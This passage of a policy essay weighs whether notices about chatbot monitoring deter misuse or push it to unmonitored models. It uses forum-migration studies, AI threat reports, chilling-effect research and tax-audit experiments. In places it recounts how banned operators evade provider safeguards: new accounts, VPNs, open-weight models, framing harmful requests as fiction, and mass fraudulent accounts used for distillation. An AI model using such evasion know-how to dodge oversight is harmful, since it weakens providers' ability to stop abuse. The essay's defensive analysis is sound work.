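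Studies of banned forums cover a situation more like AI misuse, because the people who moved had been in trouble for breaking rules. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two Reddit communities to the websites their leaders set up. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020 after earlier sanctions for violent comments. The other was r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntarily celibate men, which Reddit banned in November 2017.

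The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move, and looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted on Reddit before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Accounts that posted on the new site after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Usernames found on both | 8,651 | 286 |
| Posts on Reddit before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
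| Posts on the new site after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

These figures put rough limits on how many people moved. If only people who kept their usernames moved, then 11 percent of r/The_Donald's posters and just under 2 percent of r/Incels' posters did. If everyone on the new sites came from Reddit, the shares would be 48 percent and 13 percent. In either case, most of these posters did not post on the new site within four months.

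The new sites also attracted fewer newcomers. The r/The_Donald community gained about 78 fewer per day, a drop of 30 percent from its earlier average, and the r/Incels community, which had been growing quickly, gained about 215 fewer.

It is less clear whether the communities wrote less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that when the communities moved, daily posts suddenly dropped from their earlier trend, by 55 percent for r/The_Donald and 73 percent for r/Incels. Over the full 120 days, r/The_Donald's total fell by only about 10 percent, and r/Incels' total rose by 15 percent. These totals include some days of apparent spam, which the researchers left out of their estimates of the sudden drop. They suspect that much of the later growth on r/The_Donald's new site came from the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed.

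Posts per account rose sharply, from 37 to 73 for r/The_Donald and from 20 to 181 for r/Incels, but this doesn't show that the bans made people angrier or more active. The people who moved had already been unusually active. Those whose usernames the researchers could match had averaged 127 and 320 posts on Reddit, and they typically posted 43 percent and 31 percent less after the move.

In both communities, the most active quarter of these matched users cut their posting by roughly three-quarters. The least active quarter posted more than before, about twice as much for r/The_Donald and nearly four times as much for r/Incels. Some of each change was probably a return to normal after unusually busy or quiet months.

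Some behaviour did get worse. The researchers used Google software to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned one of the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. For r/The_Donald, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, from about 2 percent to about 3. The increase then shrank at a rate that would cancel it in about five months, though it may have levelled off first. For r/Incels, toxicity did not change significantly.

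When a community shrinks but its behaviour worsens, the total harm it does can rise or fall. If the rise in toxicity applied to all of r/The_Donald's posts, the community produced 36 percent fewer toxic posts just after the move, because it made 45 percent as many posts as before and each was about 1.4 times as likely to be toxic. Over the full 120 days, it made only 10 percent fewer posts, so the number of toxic posts may have risen.

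These cases probably overstate how many people would leave a chatbot because of a notice. Reddit's users could no longer post in their old forums, while someone who reads a notice can keep using the chatbot. The communities' leaders had also prepared the new sites and urged everyone to join them.

In another way, though, the cases understate the harm of displacement with AI. A forum member who moves to a smaller site loses most of his audience, but a fraudster who writes his letters with a chatbot can switch to another and keep sending them to the same victims, because he doesn't reach them through the chatbot.

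### Banned users who come back

For AI users, the closest evidence comes from companies' reports on people they have banned. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned more accounts belonging to "Stop News", a covert Russian influence operation it had already disrupted the year before. The operators had returned to ChatGPT, but they generated far fewer images and asked it to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video models.

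The same report has a clearer case of one actor using two companies' services. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI recognised the people behind it as users it had banned in 2024. They may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or been using both services all along. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report.

An operation can also continue after losing access to a chatbot. OpenAI banned a small network, probably based in China, that was writing posts about the Philippines and Vietnam. Some of the network's X accounts stayed active after the ban.

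A banned account can be easy to replace, and losing one matters very little to an operation that runs thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each.

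After OpenAI found a network of scammers around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, it banned their accounts and blocked them from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The block makes it harder for the scammers to return, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many got back in.

Some people in scam networks may have no real choice. OpenAI points out that gangs in Southeast Asia trap workers with debt and coercion, so a person running a scam may also be a victim. A worker who faces punishment for missing a target is unlikely to stop because of a monitoring notice, even if he believes it.

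### People who stay where they can be seen

Many of the people in these reports seem to have worried very little about the chatbot's maker seeing what they typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people working on romance scams in Cambodia. A few of them gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

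The refusal moved the planning elsewhere, but the user returned to the service, which gave OpenAI's investigators a detailed account of the campaign. It had reached hardly anyone. The most-viewed meme they found on one site had 108 views, and the campaign's YouTube videos had no more than four each. Nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT would have made the campaign more successful.

*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses. A bureaucrat who has to write a weekly report may care more about good English than about secrecy.

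Other users kept using the service but hid their location. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group of banned Russian users had reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location. Chinese operators also used VPNs, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They could have run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they didn't.

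One possible reason is that they had little to lose. An American company can close the account of someone working for a foreign government, but it can't easily get that person arrested. These users may have thought detection quite likely and still expected almost no penalty. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how a monitoring notice would affect a fraudster in the United States, who could more easily be arrested.

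Threat reports also cover only people who got caught. Suppose a company bans 100 fraudsters. Fifty give up, 35 move to open-weight models, and 15 open new accounts, ten of which the company finds. Its next report could describe ten determined offenders who ignored a ban, but it would omit the 50 who stopped and the 35 who moved.

Companies choose which of the cases they catch to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse. The Poipet investigation began with leads from WhatsApp, according to KOCPC's *Cambodian scam syndicates used ChatGPT to forge passports and manage debt ledgers* (2026). Without those leads, OpenAI might have found the network later or not at all.

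### The price of leaving

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. This gap matters more for some tasks than for others. An open-weight model can write a convincing begging letter, but may not be able to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

A user who expects a penalty on the monitored service will prefer to move if

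v₂ − c > v₁ − (p × s)

Here v₁ is the value to him of the monitored service's answer, v₂ is the value of the answer he could get elsewhere, and c is the trouble of switching. As before, p is his perceived chance of getting caught and s is what he would lose. Rearranging gives

p × s > (v₁ − v₂) + c

The right-hand side is what a user loses by leaving the monitored model. For a man writing fraudulent letters, that model's answer might be worth 100 and an open-weight model's 95. If the effort of switching is equivalent to a loss of 3, he loses 8 by leaving. For an intruder who needs the most capable model, the two answers might be worth 100 and 30, so with the same switching effort he loses 73. A notice that raises the expected penalty to 20 would make the letter-writer leave, while the intruder would stay and perhaps disguise his activity better.

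A wide capability gap between models helps keep users where a company can see them. It can also deter misuse instead of displacing it. If no other model could do what the intruder wants, he would gain nothing by leaving, and an expected penalty above 100 would make him give up.

That protection lasts only until open-weight models become equally good at the task. A delay of some months may still be useful, for example if it gives the bank time to fix its software.

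The published cases suggest that much misuse doesn't need the strongest model. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an instance of illicit distillation, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, and the rest involved its weaker ones. Fable's stronger safeguards may have kept some of these users from choosing it, but people who can manage with a weaker model would probably lose less by switching to an open-weight one.

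Users who switch may still be monitored. Many will not want to run a large model on their own computer, so they may pay another company to run it for them. That company could also keep records, ban them, or report them to the police.

### When a notice does more harm than good

A notice can reduce misuse on one service and still increase the total harm. In an invented example, people make 1,000 harmful attempts on a monitored service, and 10 percent succeed, causing 100 harms. The company then adds a notice, and attempts on its service fall by 300. People give up on 100 of those attempts and move the other 200 to a service with weaker safeguards, where 50 percent succeed, causing 100 harms. If 10 percent of the 700 remaining attempts still succeed, they cause another 70, so the total rises from 100 to 170.

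The monitored service now has 700 attempts and 70 harms. The 200 attempts that moved cause another 100 harms, for a total of 170. The company would see harm on its own service fall by 30 percent, while overall harm rose by 70 percent.

This assumes that every success does equal damage. A weaker model may write a less persuasive letter or a less effective program. If each success on the other service does only 30 percent as much damage, the 100 successes there count as 30, and the total is 70 + 30 = 100, the same as without the notice.

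In general, a notice reduces total harm if

m × q₂ × d < q₁

Here m is the share of removed attempts that move elsewhere, q₁ is the success rate on the monitored service, q₂ is the success rate elsewhere, and d is the damage from a success elsewhere divided by the damage from one on the monitored service. In the example, m is two thirds, q₁ is 0.1 and q₂ is 0.5, so the notice helps only if d is below 0.3.

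The condition does not depend on how many attempts the notice removes. Removing 600 attempts instead of 300 doubles the effect, whether good or bad. The condition also gives the largest share of attempts that can move elsewhere before total harm rises.

| Success rate on the monitored service | Success rate elsewhere | Damage per success elsewhere | Largest share that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
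| 10% | 10% | Same | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | Same | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | Same | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% as much | 67% |
| 2% | 50% | Same | 4% |
| 2% | 50% | 30% as much | 13% |

The last two rows weaken the case for a prominent notice at careful companies. If a service already blocks 98 percent of harmful attempts, scaring people away from it prevents very little misuse, and even a few who go elsewhere can undo the benefit. The case is stronger for a service whose safeguards often fail.

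The condition counts each attempt that moves elsewhere as one attempt, but someone with an open-weight model can try a thousand times without risking a ban. It also ignores the information a company loses when a user leaves. A person who stays on the monitored service might reveal a planned attack in time for someone to stop it, but nobody would see the same messages if that person ran a model on their own computer.

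Concealment can increase harm even if nobody leaves. Suppose users disguise the 700 remaining attempts better, so that 12 percent succeed instead of 10. Harms on the monitored service then rise from 70 to 84, and the total in the break-even version of the example rises from 100 to 114.

### Would casual users bother to move?

One could reply that only determined people switch services, while casual users give up. If so, m is small and a notice is likely to do some good.

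The Reddit study gives this reply some support. The r/The_Donald members whose usernames appeared on the new site had posted more than three times as often as the average member, and those from r/Incels 16 times as often. However, well-known posters had more reason to keep their usernames, so the researchers may have missed many casual members who moved under new ones. The DuckDuckGo figures also fit this reply, since the great majority of Google's users stayed even after months of alarming news.

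But some casual users did move. A quarter of the matched r/The_Donald members had posted fewer than seven times in the 120 days before the move, and they still appeared on the new site. Switching chatbots takes even less commitment than joining a new community, especially for someone who already has accounts with two chatbots. Some of the South Koreans who shared a ChatGPT account opened separate free accounts just to ask private questions.

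Nobody has measured m for chatbot users, and it probably differs a lot between a teenager asking for something nasty as a joke and a professional fraudster. This matters because a small number of committed users may do most of the damage. Suppose the notice removes 300 attempts, 250 from casual users, who all give up, and 50 from professionals, who all move elsewhere. Only 17 percent of the removed attempts have moved, which is below the table's 20 percent limit for the case where successes elsewhere do the same damage.

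If every success did equal damage, the notice would reduce total harm slightly, from 100 to 95. Suppose instead that each success by a professional does ten times as much damage as one by a casual user. On the monitored service, where 10 percent of attempts succeed, the 250 casual attempts would have done 25 units of damage and the 50 professional attempts would have done 50, so the notice prevents 75 units there. But the professionals do 250 units of damage on the other service, where half of attempts succeed.

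## What monitoring costs lawful users

Most people who read a monitoring notice are not misusing the system, but the notice can still harm them. A woman who wants to know whether there is a tracker on her phone might decide not to ask, which is known as a chilling effect. If she does ask, the software might wrongly flag her as a stalker and send her conversation to a reviewer.

### Nineteen news stories

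In 2026, Festic and colleagues published the strongest experiment on chilling effects. For six weeks in autumn 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating or health apps. Participants were randomly shown one of two versions. Seventy percent of the time, the notification and article dealt with the collection of people's data. Otherwise, they covered the same subject without mentioning data collection.

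Participants thought the study was about reading news online. One of the ordinary articles reported on a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how someone might use the data.

After each article, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. They also said whether they would feel comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. For some subjects, they could either answer a personal question or say they did not feel comfortable answering it online.

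| Comfort with | Same person, after a story about surveillance | People who happened to get more of these stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | 0.17 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Searching for information | Odds 13% lower | Lower (p = 0.03) |
| Disclosing personal information | Odds 23% lower | No significant difference (p = 0.39) |

The effects in the middle column are real but small. If 70 percent of people would normally feel comfortable searching, a 13 percent cut in the odds would lower that to 67 percent.

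The last column is weak evidence either way on whether the effect builds up, because chance gave most people a similar number of surveillance stories, usually around 13 out of 19. Few people had very high or very low exposure to compare. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between reading only surveillance stories and reading none was a drop of 0.42 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.93 points, more than five times the effect in the middle column, to a rise of 0.09.

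It is also unclear how the stories worked. They raised people's agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, yet comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. The statements may have been too general to detect a new worry about one app, or the surveillance versions may have been more upsetting to read. Festic and colleagues also left out two of the 19 topics because the stories about them had not made people feel more watched.

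The experiment mainly measured comfort rather than everyday behavior. The only measures that required action were pasting a link and answering a question, both within a university study. In later focus groups, 33 participants said they trusted the university, and some thought they held back more in ordinary life. If they were right, the experiment underestimates the effect, but people are not very good judges of what they would otherwise have said.

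Some people may have become more comfortable sharing their opinions. Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect ranged across people from a drop of about 0.5 points to a rise of 0.17. They suggest that some people may want to assert their freedom when it is threatened.

A news article about surveillance is more like reports of the Florida arrest than like a line of text beneath a chat window. Festic and colleagues summarise an experiment by Stoycheff (2023) that tested something closer to that line of text. In it, 540 Americans saw a website with either a privacy notice that suggested surveillance or signs of content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the privacy notice led to chilling effects.

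### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

Edward Snowden's revelations let researchers study what people did instead of what they said. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

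Average monthly views were 19 percent lower after June 2013 than before. A simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a slow decline, so Penney also fitted this model:

views = a + (b × month) + (c × after) + (d × months since June 2013)

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on. The number c is the sudden change in June 2013, and d is the change in the monthly trend afterwards.

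| Wikipedia articles | Sudden change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% fewer views |
| The same without "Hamas" | 24% fewer |
| 30 of those that people rated as most sensitive | 26% fewer |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% fewer, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% fewer |

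Penney left out the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had increased its traffic. It had more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. For the remaining articles, the trend in views also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 a month to a loss of 26,000.

News reports focused on the biggest drop, but Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent of its views that month, which leaves roughly 10 percent for the surveillance news to explain. The comparison with articles about security agencies is also less clear than Penney suggests, because finding one fall statistically significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differed. In a version of the model that corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, the gap is wider, at 25 percent against 7.

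Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each of a set of subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so most of the subjects evidently didn't frighten people much.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the article view counts covered only desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which can't easily explain a sudden drop but could explain some of the later decline. The shift also weakens the comparison with Wikipedia's total traffic, which Penney counted across all platforms.

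A more serious objection arose when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its surveillance and Penney's analysis became evidence. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019), a statistician working for the US Justice Department, noted that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first revelations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may have led people to read about terrorism. Penney's model allows for a break only in June, so it could attribute some of this earlier fall to Snowden's revelations.

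Salzberg was working for the opposing side, but anyone can check the dates. He also reports that views up to 2018 stayed at about the level of 2012 to 2014. This is evidence against a permanent chilling effect, though a temporary one remains possible. Penney describes another study, of Bing searches, in which people changed their behaviour after the revelations but the changes "faded quickly".

The other main study, Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble. Searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 10 percent after the revelations. An earlier estimate for the United States alone was a drop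 of about 5 percent, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. Lawfare gives "eating disorder" as an example. This drop matters more for chatbots than a drop in searches for dirty bombs, because someone who stops searching about an eating disorder may be delaying getting help.

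Marthews and Tucker ran the same test on 2012, using a date in June when nothing relevant had happened, and found no effect. But this check can't rule out a problem with their comparison terms. Fifty of the 282 terms came from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2013, and some were probably on it because of events in the second half of the year. Searches for those terms would have risen after June anyway, so searches for the sensitive terms would seem to have fallen by comparison even if nobody had avoided searching for the sensitive terms. This problem is less worrying for the United States, where the result was similar when Marthews and Tucker looked only at the five weeks on either side of the revelations, although the effect in other countries was smaller over that period.

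Google's figures also don't show whether people stopped searching or searched elsewhere. The move to DuckDuckGo was tiny compared with Google's total traffic, but so is the number of sensitive searches. If the people who moved were mostly those making sensitive searches, they could account for much of the fall.

### Studies that found little

Most people surveyed say that surveillance has not changed what they do. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 percent of Americans who knew about the surveillance programmes had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect attention from the authorities. About 71 percent believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, yet 89 percent had not changed what they did online.

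Some experiments and traffic studies have also found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught some of 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or ways to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed their behaviour. Those who learned the facts even showed smaller chilling effects over time.

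This may be consistent with the Swiss experiment. An article about women deleting an app suggests to readers that they could be harmed, while a lesson on data collection may replace a vague fear with a more accurate idea of the risk. The students may also have already known most of what the lesson covered.

Maaß, Wortelker and Rott (2024) studied more than 7 million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of comments that disappeared rose slightly in the first two months, but they found no other sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. However, the law mainly put pressure on the platforms, so people posting lawful comments had little new to fear. People who comment publicly on a political party's page may also be less inhibited than most.

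These results suggest that ordinary people hold back a little when reminded of surveillance, but that many don't and the effect may not last. A small average effect can still matter if the questions people hold back are the ones they most need to ask.

### What people tell chatbots

Someone who types "headache nausea" into a search engine reveals a topic, but might explain much more in a chat. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis imagines a user who has had these symptoms for three weeks, is terrified that they are serious, and has not told his wife because her mother is ill. People also use chatbots to talk about grief or to prepare for a legal dispute.

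According to research that Christakis cites, people confide in chatbots because they feel anonymous and less afraid of being judged. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025), an opinion article, adds that people tell chatbots about intimate, criminal or medical matters they would not be comfortable discussing with a person. A notice that staff may read the conversation takes away the feeling of anonymity that made these people willing to talk.

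Monitoring could do the most harm to people who are afraid of their own thoughts. A man who imagines hurting his brother might want to ask whether this is normal and how to find a therapist. If he thinks the company might call the police, he may tell nobody. The fall in searches for sensitive terms outside the United States suggests that fear can have this effect. So do the people who rang the Stop It Now helpline after seeing Pornhub's warning, several of whom feared they were on a watch list. The helpline had no way to count those who were too frightened to call.

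Monitoring also depends on users saying what they are thinking. Suppose 1,000 users would tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, and ten of them are planning an attack. Without a monitoring notice, reviewers would identify eight of the ten. A prominent notice leads 30 percent of planners and non-planners alike to keep quiet, so reviewers see only seven planners and identify five or six. Of the other 990 users, 297 say nothing. If the chatbot would have persuaded one in 20 of those 297 to see a therapist, about 15 fewer people get treatment.

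These figures are invented, and the notice might also deter some of the ten from attacking. But someone could read the notice, stop telling the chatbot about the attack and still carry it out.

Privacy worries do not always stop people from disclosing sensitive things. Christakis cites a Deloitte survey in which 62 percent of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with a chatbot, even though respondents named privacy and security as the main condition for trusting it. Many of the ChatGPT users Tran's team surveyed also discussed their health despite doubting that their chats were private.

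This is a good reason to doubt that a notice would silence most users, but it doesn't show that they would talk as freely as before. In a British study that Christakis also mentions, 76 percent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Some of them presumably talk freely because they misunderstand those risks, and an effective notice would correct that misunderstanding.

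The reply also creates a problem for supporters of prominent notices. If a notice doesn't stop worried people from typing whatever they like, it may not deter much misuse either, except among people who feel they have more to lose.

### A thousand false flags

People who keep talking can still suffer from the software's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of a service's 1,000,000 users are seriously misusing it. The software flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 people who are misusing the service and about 1,000 who are not, so only about 8 percent of the flags are right.

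The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (m × c) / [(m × c) + (1 − m) × f]

Here m is the share of users who misuse the service, c is the share of misusers the software catches, and f is the share of lawful users it wrongly flags.

| People misusing the service, per million | Share caught | Lawful users wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
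| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

Cutting the rate of wrong flags improves the result a lot, but catching more of the guilty users hardly does, because almost all the flags fall on the much larger group of innocent users. The last row shows why the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse are also the hardest to look for without disturbing other people.

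Reviewers can correct most of the mistakes, but only by reading the conversations. If they confirm 80 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones, the company bans 72 people who misused the service and 50 lawful users. Its staff have also read the private conversations of about 950 other lawful users.

The risk to an average lawful user is still tiny. One in 1,000 has a conversation read, and one in 20,000 loses an account. If a wrongful ban is a loss of 2,000 units, as in the early examples, the expected loss is 0.1 units, far too little to deter anyone from asking a question worth 50.

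But some lawful users draw more false flags than others. People who write crime novels or fear that a partner is tracking them use many of the words that trigger flags. Suppose that 1 percent of lawful users, or about 10,000 people, receive 90 percent of the false flags. Each of them then has a 9 percent chance of having a conversation read by a reviewer and about a 1 in 220 chance of being wrongly banned. Their expected loss is 9 units each, 90 times the average. The woman who fears a tracker on her phone would probably be in this group.

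These figures cover one round of scanning. If the software wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of lawful users each month, it would flag about 12,000 of them within a year.

A monitoring notice could affect many more people than flagging does. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom misuse it. If the notice deters 20 of those 100 and makes 1 percent of lawful users drop one question that would have helped them, lawful users give up about 500 questions for each person deterred. That might be worthwhile if the 20 were planning attacks and the questions were trivial, but it would do far more harm than good if the 20 were writing fake reviews and some of the questions were about chest pains.

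### Ways to lower the cost

A company can flag fewer people. If a stricter setting cut the wrong flags in the example from 1,000 to 100 but caught only 60 of the 100 misusers, staff would leave 900 more lawful users alone and miss 30 more misusers. This tradeoff could make sense for spam but not for bomb-making, so a company might use different settings for different kinds of misuse.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, in which a user could open a clearly labelled space for health and wellbeing. The company would not use these chats to train models or choose advertisements, would keep any personal profile separate from the rest of the service, and would delete the chats quickly. Staff could read them only in exceptional cases under set criteria, and a permanent log would record each time they did. Sealed Mode would restrict what the company can do with a chat, whereas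 existing incognito modes mainly keep it out of the user's own history.

Christakis wants to preserve safety monitoring and says his proposals need testing, but some loss of detection seems unavoidable. If the company deletes chats within days, it can't notice that someone has asked a series of harmless-looking questions over several months. People could also choose the sealed space to hide misuse. A would-be poisoner might ask about dangerous doses while posing as a worried patient.

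Hardware could provide some of the protection that would otherwise depend on a company's promise. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can neither keep nor see the data. A chatbot on such a system could still refuse harmful requests, but reviewers could not read a suspicious chat unless the designers had given the software a way to release it. If they had, users would have to trust the company about when it releases chats. If the system were fully sealed, the company would have to give up most bans and police referrals.

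Another approach is to study misuse without identifying anyone. Software could report that requests for fake invoices had doubled, for example, without showing who made them. Differential privacy, which Christakis mentions among the available techniques, puts a mathematical limit on what such a report can reveal. For any possible result, it requires that

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

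and the same with the two sides swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular woman's chats were in the data.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published number is typically off by about 10. That hardly matters if 3,000 people asked for fake invoices, but it makes a count of three almost meaningless. The company can use this kind of analysis to see whether misuse is rising or falling, including after it introduces a notice, but not to stop a particular person, because even an exact count would not identify whom to ban.

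A warrant requirement would address fear of the police more directly. One version would require police to get a judge's approval before they obtain any chat. This would not reduce the company's own scanning, and it would reduce detection only slightly if emergencies were exempt. A stricter version would also stop the company from volunteering a chat to the police without a judge's approval. The delay could be dangerous when someone threatens to act that day, and some worrying chats would not contain enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

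The stricter rule would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of the man with the tracking software, almost all of the expected loss came from the small chance that the company would report him. If he knew the company needed a judge's approval first, he would probably think a report even less likely. The same rule might reassure the man who is afraid of his own violent thoughts, if he had heard of it.

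A more exact notice would be a smaller change than any of these. A notice such as "We may review conversations and share them with the authorities" could worry almost anyone. A company could say that it reports only credible threats of serious harm to the police, and that asking about an illness, a debt or a past crime will not lead to a report. The r/science notice listed what moderators would remove, and newcomers commented more. The Austrian students who learned how data collection worked did not become more inhibited.

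Exact wording also has drawbacks. The company would have to keep its promises even when they covered something troubling that a reviewer had found. It would also tell people which stories are safe to use. If it promised never to report a past crime, someone planning a crime could phrase his questions as if he had already committed it.

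## Announced and secret monitoring compared

A company that wants to catch people misusing its chatbot has a reason to keep its monitoring secret, because a notice would warn them. Secret monitoring catches more of them, but it can't deter people who don't know about it.

Suppose 100 people set out to misuse a service. With secret monitoring, the company catches 40 of them before they do any harm, and the other 60 succeed. If it announces the monitoring, 30 people give up. The other 70 are more careful, so the company catches only 30 percent of them, and 49 succeed. The notice has reduced the harm even though the company catches about half as many people. If only 10 had given up and the company had still caught 30 percent of the rest, 63 would have succeeded, and secrecy would have been better.

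In general, announcing the monitoring reduces harm if

(1 − d) × (1 − c₂) < 1 − c₁

Here d is the share of people who give up because of the notice, c₁ is the share the company catches when monitoring is secret, and c₂ is the share of the remaining people it catches after the announcement.

| Caught if monitoring is secret | Caught if it is announced | Share who must give up for the notice to help |
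|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | More than 5% |
| 40% | 30% | More than 14% |
| 40% | 20% | More than 25% |
| 90% | 80% | More than 50% |

The last row shows that a notice that helps people hide does the most harm when a company's detection is very good. When the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the share of attempted misusers who get through doubles, from 10 to 20 percent. The example leaves out people who move to another service, and counting them would make the notice look worse.

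### Letters that announce an audit

Tax authorities have tested announcements far more thoroughly than AI companies have. They can send letters to randomly chosen people and then compare what those people report with what people who got no letter report.

In January 1995, Minnesota's tax department sent 1,724 taxpayers a letter saying it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared them with similar people who received no letter. Among those with incomes up to $100,000, the letter raised state tax payments by an average of $87, or about 6 percent. The department had included extra people from groups it thought more likely to evade tax. After Coleman adjusted for this, the increase was $41 and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.095).

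The letter had a much larger effect on people who had more opportunity to cheat because they had business or farm income and paid estimated tax. They paid $186 more, compared with $36 more for everyone else in these income groups.

The prospect of an audit may have led people with incomes above $100,000 to report less income. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod write that this group's reported income "fell sharply" relative to the control group. In the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* (2001), Slemrod suggested that some may have expected the audit to end in a negotiation, and so reported a low income as their opening offer.

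The evidence for this fall is weak. High earners who got the letter paid $288 less on average, but the standard error was $2,482, so the average is almost uninformative. Coleman did find a significant fall with a test based on ranks, which a few very large incomes can't distort. If the effect is real, some people who are sure they will be checked prepare for the check instead of behaving better. A chatbot user might similarly pretend that a harmful request is for a novel.

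*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a larger experiment in Denmark that tested unannounced checks and then announced ones. In 2007, inspectors audited about half of some 42,800 taxpayers without warning, contacting them only if something looked wrong. The following year, the average change in reported income was 2,554 kroner higher in the audited group than in the unaudited group. Secret checks can therefore deter people later, once those who were caught have learned that the checks exist.

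In 2008, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both groups. It told some that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. Without a letter, 13.4 percent of people changed the income on their pre-filled return. The letters raised this to about 15 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from people who declared more income. The letter announcing a guaranteed audit had about twice the effect of the one announcing a 50 percent chance, as the basic model predicts.

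These letters were personal and true, and they described a risk far higher than most chatbot users face. The letters also had little effect on people audited the year before, probably because those people already thought the risk was high.

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) gives the newest pooled estimate of how messages affect tax compliance. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without any message. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points, and a message about audits or penalties raised it by another 3.2, to about 31 percent. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from the reminder alone. That part is unlikely to carry over to chatbots, because people who plan fraud don't do it out of forgetfulness.

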